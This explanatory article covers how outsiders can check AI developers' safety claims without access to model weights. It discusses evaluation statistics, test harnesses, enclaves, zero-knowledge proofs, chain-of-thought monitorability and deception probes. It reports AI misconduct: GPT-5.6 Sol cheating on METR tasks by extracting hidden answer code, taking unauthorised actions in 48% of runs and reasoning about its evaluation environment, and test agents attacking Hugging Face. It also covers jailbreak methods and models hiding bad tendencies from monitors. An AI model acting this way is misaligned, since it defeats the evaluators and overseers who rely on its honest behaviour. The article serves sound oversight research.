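# Verifiable summary disclosures about AI models: checking safety claims without releasing weights or training details

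## What a verifiable summary disclosure is and why developers are asked for one

A verifiable summary disclosure is a short published statement about an AI model, such as a test score, a rate, a range or a yes/no answer, together with evidence that lets outsiders check the statement without receiving the model. The developer mainly withholds the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who has them and the code to run them has the model. Developers of leading commercial models usually also withhold the training recipe, meaning their choices of architecture, data, computing power and method. Researchers working on verifiable disclosure draw on cryptography, computer hardware and auditing to study how much outsiders can check about a model's safety while the weights and the recipe stay secret.

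Suppose a developer announces that its new model gives dangerous answers to 2% of hazard prompts, which are test requests for help with, say, making a poison or breaking into a network. The figure comes from a simple calculation. The developer puts $N$ prompts to the model, a judge (a person or another model) marks each answer 1 if it is dangerous and 0 if it is not, and the developer publishes the average:

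$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(x_i,\, f(x_i, W)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $f(x_i, W)$ is the answer of the model with weights $W$, and $J$ is the judge's mark. With 500 prompts and 10 dangerous answers, $s$ is 0.02. An outsider sees $s$ but usually little of what is on the right side of the equation. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, discuss a similar claim, that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench, a benchmark for such refusals. To evaluate this claim, they argue, a reader needs the prompts, the judging protocol, the scoring rubric and an identifier for the exact version of the model. Developers typically withhold the prompts and the instructions to raters, and don't explain why they chose their threshold.

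Outsiders can sometimes run their own test, but a different result would prove little, because the difference might come from the prompts, the judge, the model or the harness (the software, tools and scoring rules used to test a model). *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) adds that repeating a benchmark is expensive, and that many models with serious effects on people, such as those that screen job applications, have no public interface. Readers therefore have to take the developer's results on trust, and a dishonest developer can invent the model's answers or its average score.

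Publishing everything would remove the doubt, but it would also let anyone run, copy or alter the model using its weights, or use the test prompts to train the next model to pass. To prevent such training, testers often keep a private test set, which is a set of questions hidden from developers.

Four parties have a stake in the 2% figure. The developer is the prover, the party that makes the claim and supplies the evidence. It wants others to believe the figure without having to reveal the weights or the training recipe. The verifier, who may be an auditor, a regulator or a customer, checks the evidence and wants to catch a false claim. A verifier with a private test set also needs to keep that set secret. The public wants to know whether the model is safe enough to use or to allow, and mostly has to rely on the verifier's findings. The copier is a rival who wants to reproduce the model,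 its abilities or its training recipe.

People who want to copy a model can read anything its developer publishes to reassure the public. This gives developers a respectable but also convenient reason to disclose little. *Don't Trust the Process*, a 2026 paper on AI accountability, points out that developers in a race may be tempted to misrepresent how well their systems perform, and that restricted access, which they commonly justify by citing trade secrets, privacy and security, makes this easier. Outsiders can hardly tell whether a developer is protecting a trade secret or hiding a bad result.

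### Three questions for any scheme

The tested model may not be the one in use. A developer could run the hazard test on a cautious version and serve a less cautious or cheaper one. South and colleagues see a standing incentive to do this, since a high-performing model may cost more to run and most customers could not tell the difference. A mismatch can also arise without fraud, because developers change models without announcing it, and a model behind a safety filter behaves differently from the same weights without one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading companies, would therefore have auditors confirm that the evaluated system matches the deployed one, including its configuration and context of use. Some checking methods raise the same problem because they work only on a stand-in model, a compressed or integer version that the developer uses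 for the test or proof in place of the one it serves to users.

A verifier needs to check that the developer computed the figure correctly, meaning that the stated procedure, applied to the stated model, gives the stated number. Even with the right weights, someone can drop prompts that give bad results, instruct the judge to be lenient or report a false average. Passing this check doesn't establish that the number is a good guide to danger. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, where a user can rephrase a request or shift the context over a long conversation.

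Someone trying to copy a model can learn from both the disclosed figure and the evidence for it, and often more from the evidence. South and colleagues consider a scheme in which the developer publishes every test answer along with a proof that the model produced it. Anyone could then compute the average, but they could also train a copycat model on the answers. Readers could also run audits that the developer never planned. For example, they could use the individual results of a face-recognition test to find that good overall accuracy hides much worse results for some groups of people. The developer would consider this a leak, though the public might well see it as a benefit.

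A scheme can do well on one of these questions and fail on another. For example, a correct proof doesn't help users if it is about a model nobody uses. The evidence for an accurate figure about the right model can also reveal details of the model that were meant to stay confidential.

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, treated the general problem of letting a chosen fact through while holding the rest back. Their example is the bomb-sniffing dog, from which a guard learns that a bag is safe and nothing more about its contents. They divide the task into five parts and illustrate them with a letter:

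- input privacy, the envelope that keeps the carrier from reading it;
- output privacy, the writer's choice to leave sensitive details out;
- input verification, the signature;
- output verification, the wax seal;
- flow governance, a safe whose combination only the recipient knows.

For the 2% figure, input verification checks which weights went into the test, and output verification checks the calculation. Input privacy limits what the verifier sees during the check, and output privacy limits what a reader can work out from the result. Flow governance determines who may change the arrangement later.

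Trask and colleagues also explain why ordinary methods struggle. Once a recipient holds a piece of information, no technical limit remains on its use (the copy problem). It is also hard to prove one fact without revealing others (the bundling problem). For example, a driver's licence shows a doorman a name and address when he needs only an age. A trusted inspector who sees everything avoids both problems, but then someone has to oversee the inspector. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applied the framework to AI, where it could let developers share only the necessary information and let small organisations audit information they never see.

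### The terms that the methods rely on

A hash is a short code that a standard procedure computes from a file of any size. Changing one number among billions of weights produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same code. If the developer prints the hash of the weights, $H(W)$, beside the 2% figure, anyone who later inspects the weights can recompute the code and check whether they are the ones the developer hashed.

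The hash here serves as a commitment, a short published code that ties the owner to a particular set of hidden data. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) says a commitment must be hiding, meaning that the code reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning that the owner cannot later swap the data unnoticed. A plain hash is binding, but it hides the data only if nobody can guess them. If the hidden item is a yes or a no, an outsider can hash both words and compare the results with the published code, so the owner adds a long random number before hashing. A commitment does not show that the data are what the owner claims, because the owner could have committed to the wrong weights.

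An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a sealed, encrypted part of a processor that even the machine's operator is not meant to read. Verifiers can learn what is running inside it through attestation, in which the hardware issues a report on the enclave's software and signs it with a built-in key. The signature is a code that anyone can check but only the key's holder can produce. In principle, the developer can then load its weights into the enclave, the verifier can load its private test set, and only the score comes out. The verifier has to trust the hardware and its maker instead of the developer.

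A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing beyond its truth. In the running case the statement might be: "There are weights with this hash, and on these prompts they give a dangerous-answer rate of 2%." Balan and colleagues list three requirements:

- completeness: an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement;
- soundness: no prover can convince an honest verifier of a false one;
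- zero knowledge: the exchange between them reveals nothing except that the statement is true.

Many practical systems, they note, guarantee soundness only against cheaters with limited computing power. The zkSNARKs in the title of South and colleagues' paper are compact zero-knowledge proofs that a verifier can check without exchanging messages with the prover. Such a proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement, but the statement itself is public, so if the 2% or the list of prompts is useful to a copier, the proof doesn't stop the copier from using it.

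A copier can use two main methods, extraction and distillation. Extraction means recovering a model's weights or design details from its outputs or from what others publish about it. Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of another. Distillation may reproduce much of a model's ability without its weights, so even a disclosure scheme that keeps the weights completely secret can help a copier if it releases enough of the model's answers.

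### Why outsiders want claims they can check

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by researchers from companies, universities and policy institutes, set out early and in full the idea that AI developers should make checkable claims. It defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true people can assess using evidence and arguments. This standard is deliberately much weaker than mathematical proof, since most claims about AI development will never reach certainty. The report compares this to air travel, where passengers rely on the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that support safety rather than on the manufacturer's publicity about it.

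Brundage and colleagues give three reasons for making developers' claims verifiable. First, people whom AI may harm deserve to be able to check what developers tell them. Second, users and governments can raise their standards once claims are checkable. Third, a company that cannot tell whether its rivals are cutting corners has a motive to do the same, so each could gain from evidence about the others. To supply such evidence, they recommend institutional mechanisms such as third-party audits, software mechanisms such as audit trails, and hardware mechanisms such as enclaves. They concede that not every important claim can be verified.

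By late 2026 the demand had become much more pressing. Kumari reports that most safety testing still took place inside the companies. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In September, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. Apollo, which tests models for covert disobedience, proposed that these evaluators focus on the developers' own safety claims, try to verify or falsify each one, and report publicly.

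The access that followed was narrower. OpenAI named four assessors in November, including Apollo. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article takes these terms from Apollo's own announcement.) OpenAI replied, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards yet exist for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs are meant to weaken the security and intellectual property reasons for refusing a check, because they let an assessor check a claim without seeing the protected material.

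### How checkable present disclosures are

Two audits from 2026 measured the gap. In *From Claim to Check*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and asked whether a reader could validate each one from the information released with it. On Chaudhury's own six-field rubric, 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The others failed mainly because of ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test protocol and missing access to the context of the evaluation. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and the sample is small. Even if the claims were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 33%. The uncertainty is probably greater because the claims come in clusters from a few documents.

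Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, also at ICML, examined a larger set of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. They came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face (pages that describe individual models) and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford University benchmarking project. Mahule graded the claims on a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy principles and found 38.1% well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The interval around the 38.1% figure, from 33.5% to 42.8%, accounts only for chance in which claims were sampled, not for differences a new grader or scale might make. HELM reports come from a benchmark's maintainers, and most model cards on Hugging Face describe models whose weights anyone can download, so the 38.1% figure should not be used as an estimate for companies that keep their weights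 secret.

Both percentages suggest that most claims come with too little support, though they measure different things and neither measures how many claims are true. A much larger survey makes this harder to attribute to the choice of rubric. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 reported results on 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the records lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their results differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases, which is a reason not to treat a single figure as settled. A pipeline assembled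 the records from existing repositories, so some of the gaps may come from that process and not from the developers' own documents.

Vishwarupe and colleagues think the most important claims are the hardest to check. A routine machine learning result often comes with code and a fixed test set, while the claim that a model poses no serious biological risk may come with only a paragraph of prose. Mahule's low score for safety claims is consistent with this, but one audit using one scale is weak evidence.

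Two of the failures Chaudhury found, ambiguous wording and incomplete protocols, can be fixed without new technology. The developer in the running case could say which version it tested, how many prompts it used, how the judge decided and what counted as dangerous, and these details would be of little use to someone trying to copy the model. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs address the remaining failure, missing access. They also require careful wording, because a prover has to write down an exact statement before proving it.

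## Which safety measures can be summarised and checked

The access a verifier needs depends on the claim. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can test how often it gives dangerous answers. To check a claim about the model's private reasoning, weights or training run, the verifier needs material that developers don't normally release, or a technical substitute for it.

A number can also be easy to check but have little to do with safety. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. It distinguishes a criterion, which testers can measure directly (such as accuracy at arithmetic), from a construct, which they cannot (such as intelligence). In the running case, the 2% figure is a criterion and "safe" is a construct. The evidence connecting the two is fairly good for some measures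 and nonexistent for others.

### Measures that need only query access

The dangerous-answer rate can be summarised and checked, and MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, already publishes a summary of it. Its AILuminate benchmark sends chat systems prompts in 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to specialised advice on law or medicine. Each language has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test. A group of judge models marks the answers, and MLCommons then gives the system one of five grades.

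An "Excellent" grade means that fewer than 0.1% of a system's answers break the rules. The other four grades compare the system with a reference, which MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes as a composite of two of the best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. (Anyone can download an open-weight model, and parameters are the individual numbers in its weights.) "Good" means the system has between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as the reference. A grade like this gives almost no help to someone trying to copy the system, but the public can't work out an absolute violation rate from it unless MLCommons also publishes the reference's rate.

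A refusal rate is easy to measure but can be misleading. Some answers open with a refusal and then supply the dangerous instructions, while others sound cooperative but contain nothing usable. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and again from 0 to 2 on whether it gives information that would materially help someone carry it out. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale counts as a violation. A model that refuses everything would also have a perfect refusal rate, so the rate needs to be reported with another figure, such as the share of harmless requests the model refuses.

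Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's refusals, can be tested without deeper access because the attacker controls only the prompt. Maple and colleagues gave eight open-weight models 264 hazardous requests, first plainly and then disguised with known attacks such as role-play or encoding. Their summary figure is the resilience gap, the drop in the share of safe answers between the two conditions. The violation rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. For violent crime it rose from 1.56% to 16.67%. A low violation rate on plain requests is therefore weak evidence of how a model responds to jailbreaks, and the test covers only known, single-message attacks. Three of the larger models did better under attack, and Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether those models resisted the attacks or failed to understand the disguised requests.

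The judge models also make errors. Compared with human reviewers' labels, those in the jailbreak benchmark marked 16.4% of the violating answers as safe and 37.9% of the safe answers as violations. These rates cannot hold across the whole benchmark, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of all safe answers would report a violation rate of at least 37.9% even for a perfectly safe model, and the reported rate under attack was about half that. The 859 hand-labelled answers were presumably harder to judge than the rest, so an outsider can't use the published error rates to correct the published scores. MLCommons compares systems with a fixed reference partly to offset errors that affect all of them alike, but Maple and colleagues warn that the errors may differ between systems.

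Query access also requires the tester to send the prompts to whoever runs the model. Maple and colleagues left out models with secret weights partly for this reason. With open-weight models they could control who kept the prompts, whereas hosted services might store them and sometimes forbid adversarial testing. A verifier with a private test set therefore needs the developer's permission and some assurance that the developer won't keep the questions.

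### How many prompts a figure needs

Even with a perfect judge, the measured rate depends on which prompts the tester happens to draw. If the true rate is $p$ and the tester draws $N$ prompts at random, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With 1,000 prompts and a true rate of 2%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98 / 1000} \approx 0.0044$, or about 0.44 percentage points. Roughly 95% of such tests would measure a rate between 1.1% and 2.9%. With the 500 prompts of the running case, the standard error is 0.63 points. Halving the standard error requires four times as many prompts.

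A verifier who repeats the test with fresh prompts has to allow for chance in both results. If a model's true rate is 2%, two honest tests with 1,000 prompts each will differ by more than 1.2 percentage points about one time in twenty. So a verifier who finds 3% where the developer published 2% has not shown that the developer cheated. Rerunning the developer's own prompts removes most of this noise, but it only checks the developer's calculation, not how the model handles other prompts.

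A model can pass a test without a single violation and still have a violation rate above zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of getting $N$ safe answers in a row is $(1-p)^N$. For a rate of 1% and 300 prompts, that is $0.99^{300} \approx 4.9\%$, so 300 prompts without a violation show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, $N$ safe answers without a violation put the rate below about $3/N$ at the same confidence, so a claim of "below 0.1%" needs about 3,000 of them.

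The jailbreak benchmark uses too few prompts to support an "Excellent" grade. It adopts AILuminate's 0.1% threshold for that grade, but each system's score on plain requests comes from only 264 prompts. One violation would put the rate at 0.38%, so only a system with none could earn the grade, and even that result shows only that the rate is below about 1.1%. The main AILuminate test has 12,000 private prompts, which are enough to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%.

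All of this arithmetic assumes that testers draw their prompts at random from the requests that matter, which they don't. Maple and colleagues kept only requests that had drawn an unsafe answer from at least two of 12 screening models, favoured those that most of the 12 had handled safely, and then had two reviewers choose 24 for each hazard. That is a sensible way to build a hard test, but the resulting percentage describes only those prompts. It can't be used to estimate how often the model answers unsafely in ordinary use, even if more prompts are added in the same way.

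### Measures that need controlled runs

Testing a model for dangerous abilities requires more than a public chat window, because the public version may refuse the relevant requests, and long tasks require tools, an isolated computer and hours of running time. A dangerous-capability score might be the share of questions about pathogen work that a model answers correctly. A cyber range is a simulated computer network, and testers report how many ranges the model completes, or how many steps of an attack it completes on one. A time horizon expresses ability as human working time. For example, a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

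In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests leading models, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI also had the right to review the report. METR says the review covered confidentiality and changed no conclusions. It adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

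These scores matter for safety because they estimate the most a model could do if it were misused or out of control. METR considers current models' limited capability a more important barrier to catastrophic loss of control than their alignment, meaning whether they try to do what people want. A high score doesn't show that a model will cause harm, and a low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model to do its best. A rival learns from a score that an ability is within reach, but it would learn much more from the records of the runs, which show how the model solves the tasks.

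The rate at which a model takes unauthorised actions measures what it does with its abilities. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it acts beyond its authorised target. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, had done so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. A verifier would need to know the number of runs to interpret the zero, since no violations in 50 runs would still allow a true rate of almost 6%. The verifier would also have to confirm that Astra, like Sol, ran without production safeguards. This rate is more directly linked to safety than a capability score is, but the link depends on the model behaving in the test as it would elsewhere. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

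### Why the harness has to be fixed first

METR could not settle on one time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. If METR counts cheating attempts as failures, its normal rule, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it discards them, the estimate rises to 71 hours and the interval widens to 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the long tasks then have no data left. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours.

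A verifier with the same logs could confirm all three numbers, but METR considers none of them a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Estimates can also be uncertain for reasons other than cheating. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave an estimate of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

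The tools around a model, known as its harness, can matter as much as the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals a system has to work out for itself. It tests ability, not safety, but it shows the effect of a harness unusually clearly because one organisation ran the same model on the same games with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

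The two headline scores also used different reasoning effort settings, "max" for the first and "high" for the second. With both harnesses at "high", ARC Prize measured 54.8% and 99.9%. The Provider Adapter still gave 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none". In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI's own harness retained the model's reasoning and condensed its conversations.

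Readers easily miss such differences. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the lower score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large gain.

Both ARC-AGI-3 scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. For a test of dangerous ability, the higher score usually matters more, because someone who wants to misuse a model will choose the tools that work best. A safety claim should therefore state which harness the developer used and why.

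The developer also has to settle the harness specification before it sees any results. Otherwise, it could run several harnesses and publish the most flattering number. The specification should cover the model version, the reasoning effort, the tools and memory, the state of the safeguards, the number of attempts, the budget, the judge, and the rules for handling cheating and failed runs. If the developer publishes a commitment to this specification before the test starts, a verifier knows which calculation to check.

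### Measures that need the model's reasoning or internal activity

Many models reason in text before they answer, and a monitor (a person or another model) may be able to spot bad intentions in that text. Monitorability is how well this works. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists it among the ways to verify claims about models in use. But developers often hide the raw reasoning, so outsiders need special access to measure monitorability.

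Researchers have defined it in several ways:

- Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, have a model rate legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same output).
- *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) multiplies the share of true cases that a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72.
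- *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) plants something in the prompt, such as a hint, that changes the outcome. It takes the cases where the model passes with the hint present, finds the share in which the monitor attributes the result to the hint, and divides by the share of passes that the hint actually caused. If the hint caused half of the passes and the monitor flags 40% of them, the score is 0.8.

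The choice of formula can reverse a result. A monitor that flags everything scores zero on the product, because it never clears an innocent case. It scores the maximum of 1 on the hint formula, which counts only cases where the hint was present. A published monitorability score of 0.8 is therefore meaningless without the formula, the monitor and the material the monitor was allowed to read.

The evidence linking monitorability to safety is moderate. Emmons and colleagues found high monitorability in several leading models on hard problems, but they say that their method measures default behaviour and cannot replace tests against models that deliberately evade a monitor. METR warns that a future model that shows few bad tendencies may have learned to hide them, and says that ruling this out takes deep access to the developer's internal systems. A rival would learn little from the score, but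 the reasoning texts behind it are far more valuable because a rival could use them for distillation.

Other researchers train detectors on a model's activations, the numbers that pass through its layers as it reads and writes. The usual detector, a linear probe, raises an alarm when a weighted sum of these numbers is high. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes for deceptive behaviour in AI agents. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, meaning that, given one deceptive case and one honest case, it would score the deceptive one higher 97.9% of the time. A developer who published only this figure would make the probe look much more useful than it is. With the alarm set to go off on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. At the 2% rate, a log of 100,000 neutral turns would produce 2,000 false alarms.

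The agents in the same experiment were Gemini models, whose weights are secret, so the researchers replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read its activations instead. This lets outsiders build a detector without access to the tested model's internals, but the detector responds to how a stand-in model processes the text and can't show what was going on inside Gemini.

A detector's score also depends on its training examples. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) studied open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and found that probes with standard training were fragile when the style of the text changed. After training on more varied styles, the average AUROC on unseen styles was between 0.979 and 0.983 for the two model sizes Kumar reports. The weakness came from narrow training data, so a verifier needs to know the detector's training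 data as well as its score. Detectors may become good evidence about deception, but the results so far concern deception that researchers could label, and detectors may miss a model that deceives in unfamiliar ways.

### An internal statistic with no established link to safety

A developer could also publish a number computed from the weights themselves. The best-developed candidate is the local learning coefficient, which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) proposed as a measure of a model's complexity. To define it, take the trained weights and consider all nearby settings of the weights whose loss (average prediction error) is at most $\epsilon$ higher. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of this region. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

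$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

where $\lambda$ is the coefficient, $m$ is a whole number that makes a smaller correction, and $c$ is a constant. When $\lambda$ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so many slightly different settings work about equally well and the solution is simple in that sense. A classical statistical model with $d$ parameters has $\lambda = d/2$, and neural networks usually have less. Researchers estimate $\lambda$ by nudging the trained weights at random and measuring how much the loss rises on average. A verifier would need the weights and a suitable sample of data to repeat this.

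Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, found that the coefficient tracks how far a model can be compressed. They tested Pythia models, an open research family, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, rounding the weights to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss rose by 0.5. Over much of the training period, the number of values needed to stay within that limit grew linearly with the estimated coefficient ($R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). They caution that the estimates are sensitive to settings and probably differ from the true values, which are unknown for large models.

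The case for a connection with safety is theoretical. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point out that two models can do equally well on their training data and behave differently elsewhere. They imagine a simple solution that is misaligned and a complex one that does what its designers intended. In the theory, learning favours the solution with the lower value of

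$$n\,\ell + \lambda \log n$$

where $\ell$ is its loss and $n$ is the number of training samples. Suppose the misaligned solution has a loss that is 0.001 higher but a coefficient that is 10 lower. It then wins until $0.001\,n = 10 \log n$, which happens at about 117,000 samples. Training could settle on the wrong solution even though the right one fits the data better.

This is a reason to study the coefficient, but it doesn't make it a safety measure. In this example the simple solution is the bad one, but Urdshals and colleagues describe a case where the simpler model has found a general rule and the more complex one has memorised its data. So a low coefficient could be a good sign or a bad one. *Math for AI safety* (2026) adds that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning, an idealised procedure, and does not directly describe how developers train neural networks.

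There is no established link between the local learning coefficient and safety. Publishing the value, even with a flawless proof that it was correct, would not help the public judge how dangerous a model is, but it would let a rival estimate how far the model can be compressed, which affects the cost of running it.

### Measures that need company records

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, matters mainly because laws refer to it. As Ansari explains, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. Prompting a model won't reveal how much compute was used to train it, so a verifier needs records of the hardware and how long it ran, or a cryptographic proof about the training.

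More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, but the link is loose, and developers can get around it by fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts of one, or letting a smaller model work longer on each answer. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes $10^{26}$ operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only $10^{24}$ in a model that makes repeated attempts. Ansari still considers compute thresholds useful for a first screening. From the exact compute figure, a rival learns how large the training run was, which helps it estimate the size of the model or its data. It learns much less from a yes/no answer on whether the run crossed the legal threshold.

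A developer could also publish the share of its own research that its models lead. This figure matters for safety because AI systems that do much of the work of building their successors could make progress too fast for people to supervise. How well the figure measured this risk would depend on how "lead" was defined and who rated the tasks. A verifier would need a fair sample of the developer's tasks and the ability to rate them again. A rival who saw these task records would learn what the developer is working on, and even the percentage alone would reveal how much the developer relies on its own models.

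Deeper access to a model does not always produce better evidence about safety. A violation rate can be measured with prompts alone, and it describes behaviour directly, though narrowly. Measuring the local learning coefficient requires the weights, but the result does not yet indicate whether a model is dangerous. The table lists the access each measure requires and the evidence it provides.

| Measure | What a verifier needs | What it tells about safety | Strength of the link | What else a rival learns |
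|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-prompt violation rate | Queries, a prompt set and a judge | How often the model gives dangerous answers to plain requests | Fairly strong for similar requests, weak for attackers | Very little |
| Refusal rate | Queries and a prompt set | How often the model declines | Weak alone, because partial refusals and overcaution distort it | Very little |
| Jailbreak resistance | Queries, a set of attacks and a judge | How well the refusals hold up under known attacks | Moderate, and limited by judge error and new attacks | Which attacks work, if the results are detailed |
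| Dangerous-capability score or cyber-range completions | Controlled runs, often with safeguards off | What harm the model could help with or carry out | Moderate, and only if testers get its best performance | Which abilities are within reach, and methods if the run records leak |
| Time horizon | Controlled runs on long tasks, with a rule for cheating | How much work the model can do unaided | Moderate for loss of control, with very wide margins | Its standing against competitors |
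| Rate of unauthorised action | Controlled runs with clear limits on what the model may do | Whether it exceeds its permissions | Fairly direct, if the model behaves the same outside tests | Little from the rate, more from the run records |
| Monitorability | Raw reasoning texts and a stated formula | Whether a monitor could notice bad intentions | Moderate by default, unproven for evasive models | Little from the score, much from the texts |
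| Detectors trained on activations | Internal activity, or transcripts replayed through a stand-in model | Whether known kinds of deception leave a detectable trace | Promising, but many misses at low false-alarm rates | Little from the score, design details from the activations |
| Local learning coefficient | Weights and a sample of data | Nothing established | None established | Roughly how far the model can be compressed |
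| Training compute | Hardware and training records, or a proof | Whether the model may be capable enough for closer scrutiny | Weak, useful for screening | The scale of the training run |
| Share of research that AI leads | Internal task records and a rating method | How far AI is automating its own development | Plausible, but dependent on definitions and self-rating | Research priorities and reliance on AI |

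## Tying a published figure to one particular model

Every measure in the table above describes only the system that was tested. Suppose the developer in the running case measured its 2% honestly, then sent one request in twenty to a cheaper model that gives dangerous answers to 30% of hazard prompts. Users would get dangerous answers to 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4% of such prompts, even though the test report was accurate. If the developer sent every request to the cheaper model, the rate would be 30%. The 2% is useful to the public only if someone can tie it to the model that answers their requests.

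### What developers disclose about the models they serve

Outsiders can't currently tie a published figure to one particular model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that serve their own models through an API, the interface through which other software sends prompts to a model. The paper defines a silent update as an undisclosed change that materially affects how the system behaves. Its scorecard has 29 questions on matters such as version names, change notices and the link between safety tests and versions. The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8, though Meta's API was closed to most outsiders for part of the study.

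All nine companies put a version or date in their model names, and seven publish numerical safety results. None gives outsiders a way to check that the model served through the API is the one in the safety report. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't say which dated version produced which results. Anthropic came closest. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 says the tests used the final released version, but some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest across several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Taking the highest figure is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it isn't a measurement of the specific model that customers use.

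A developer can also change the model behind a name without changing the name. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek at least published these changes, so a careful customer could follow them.

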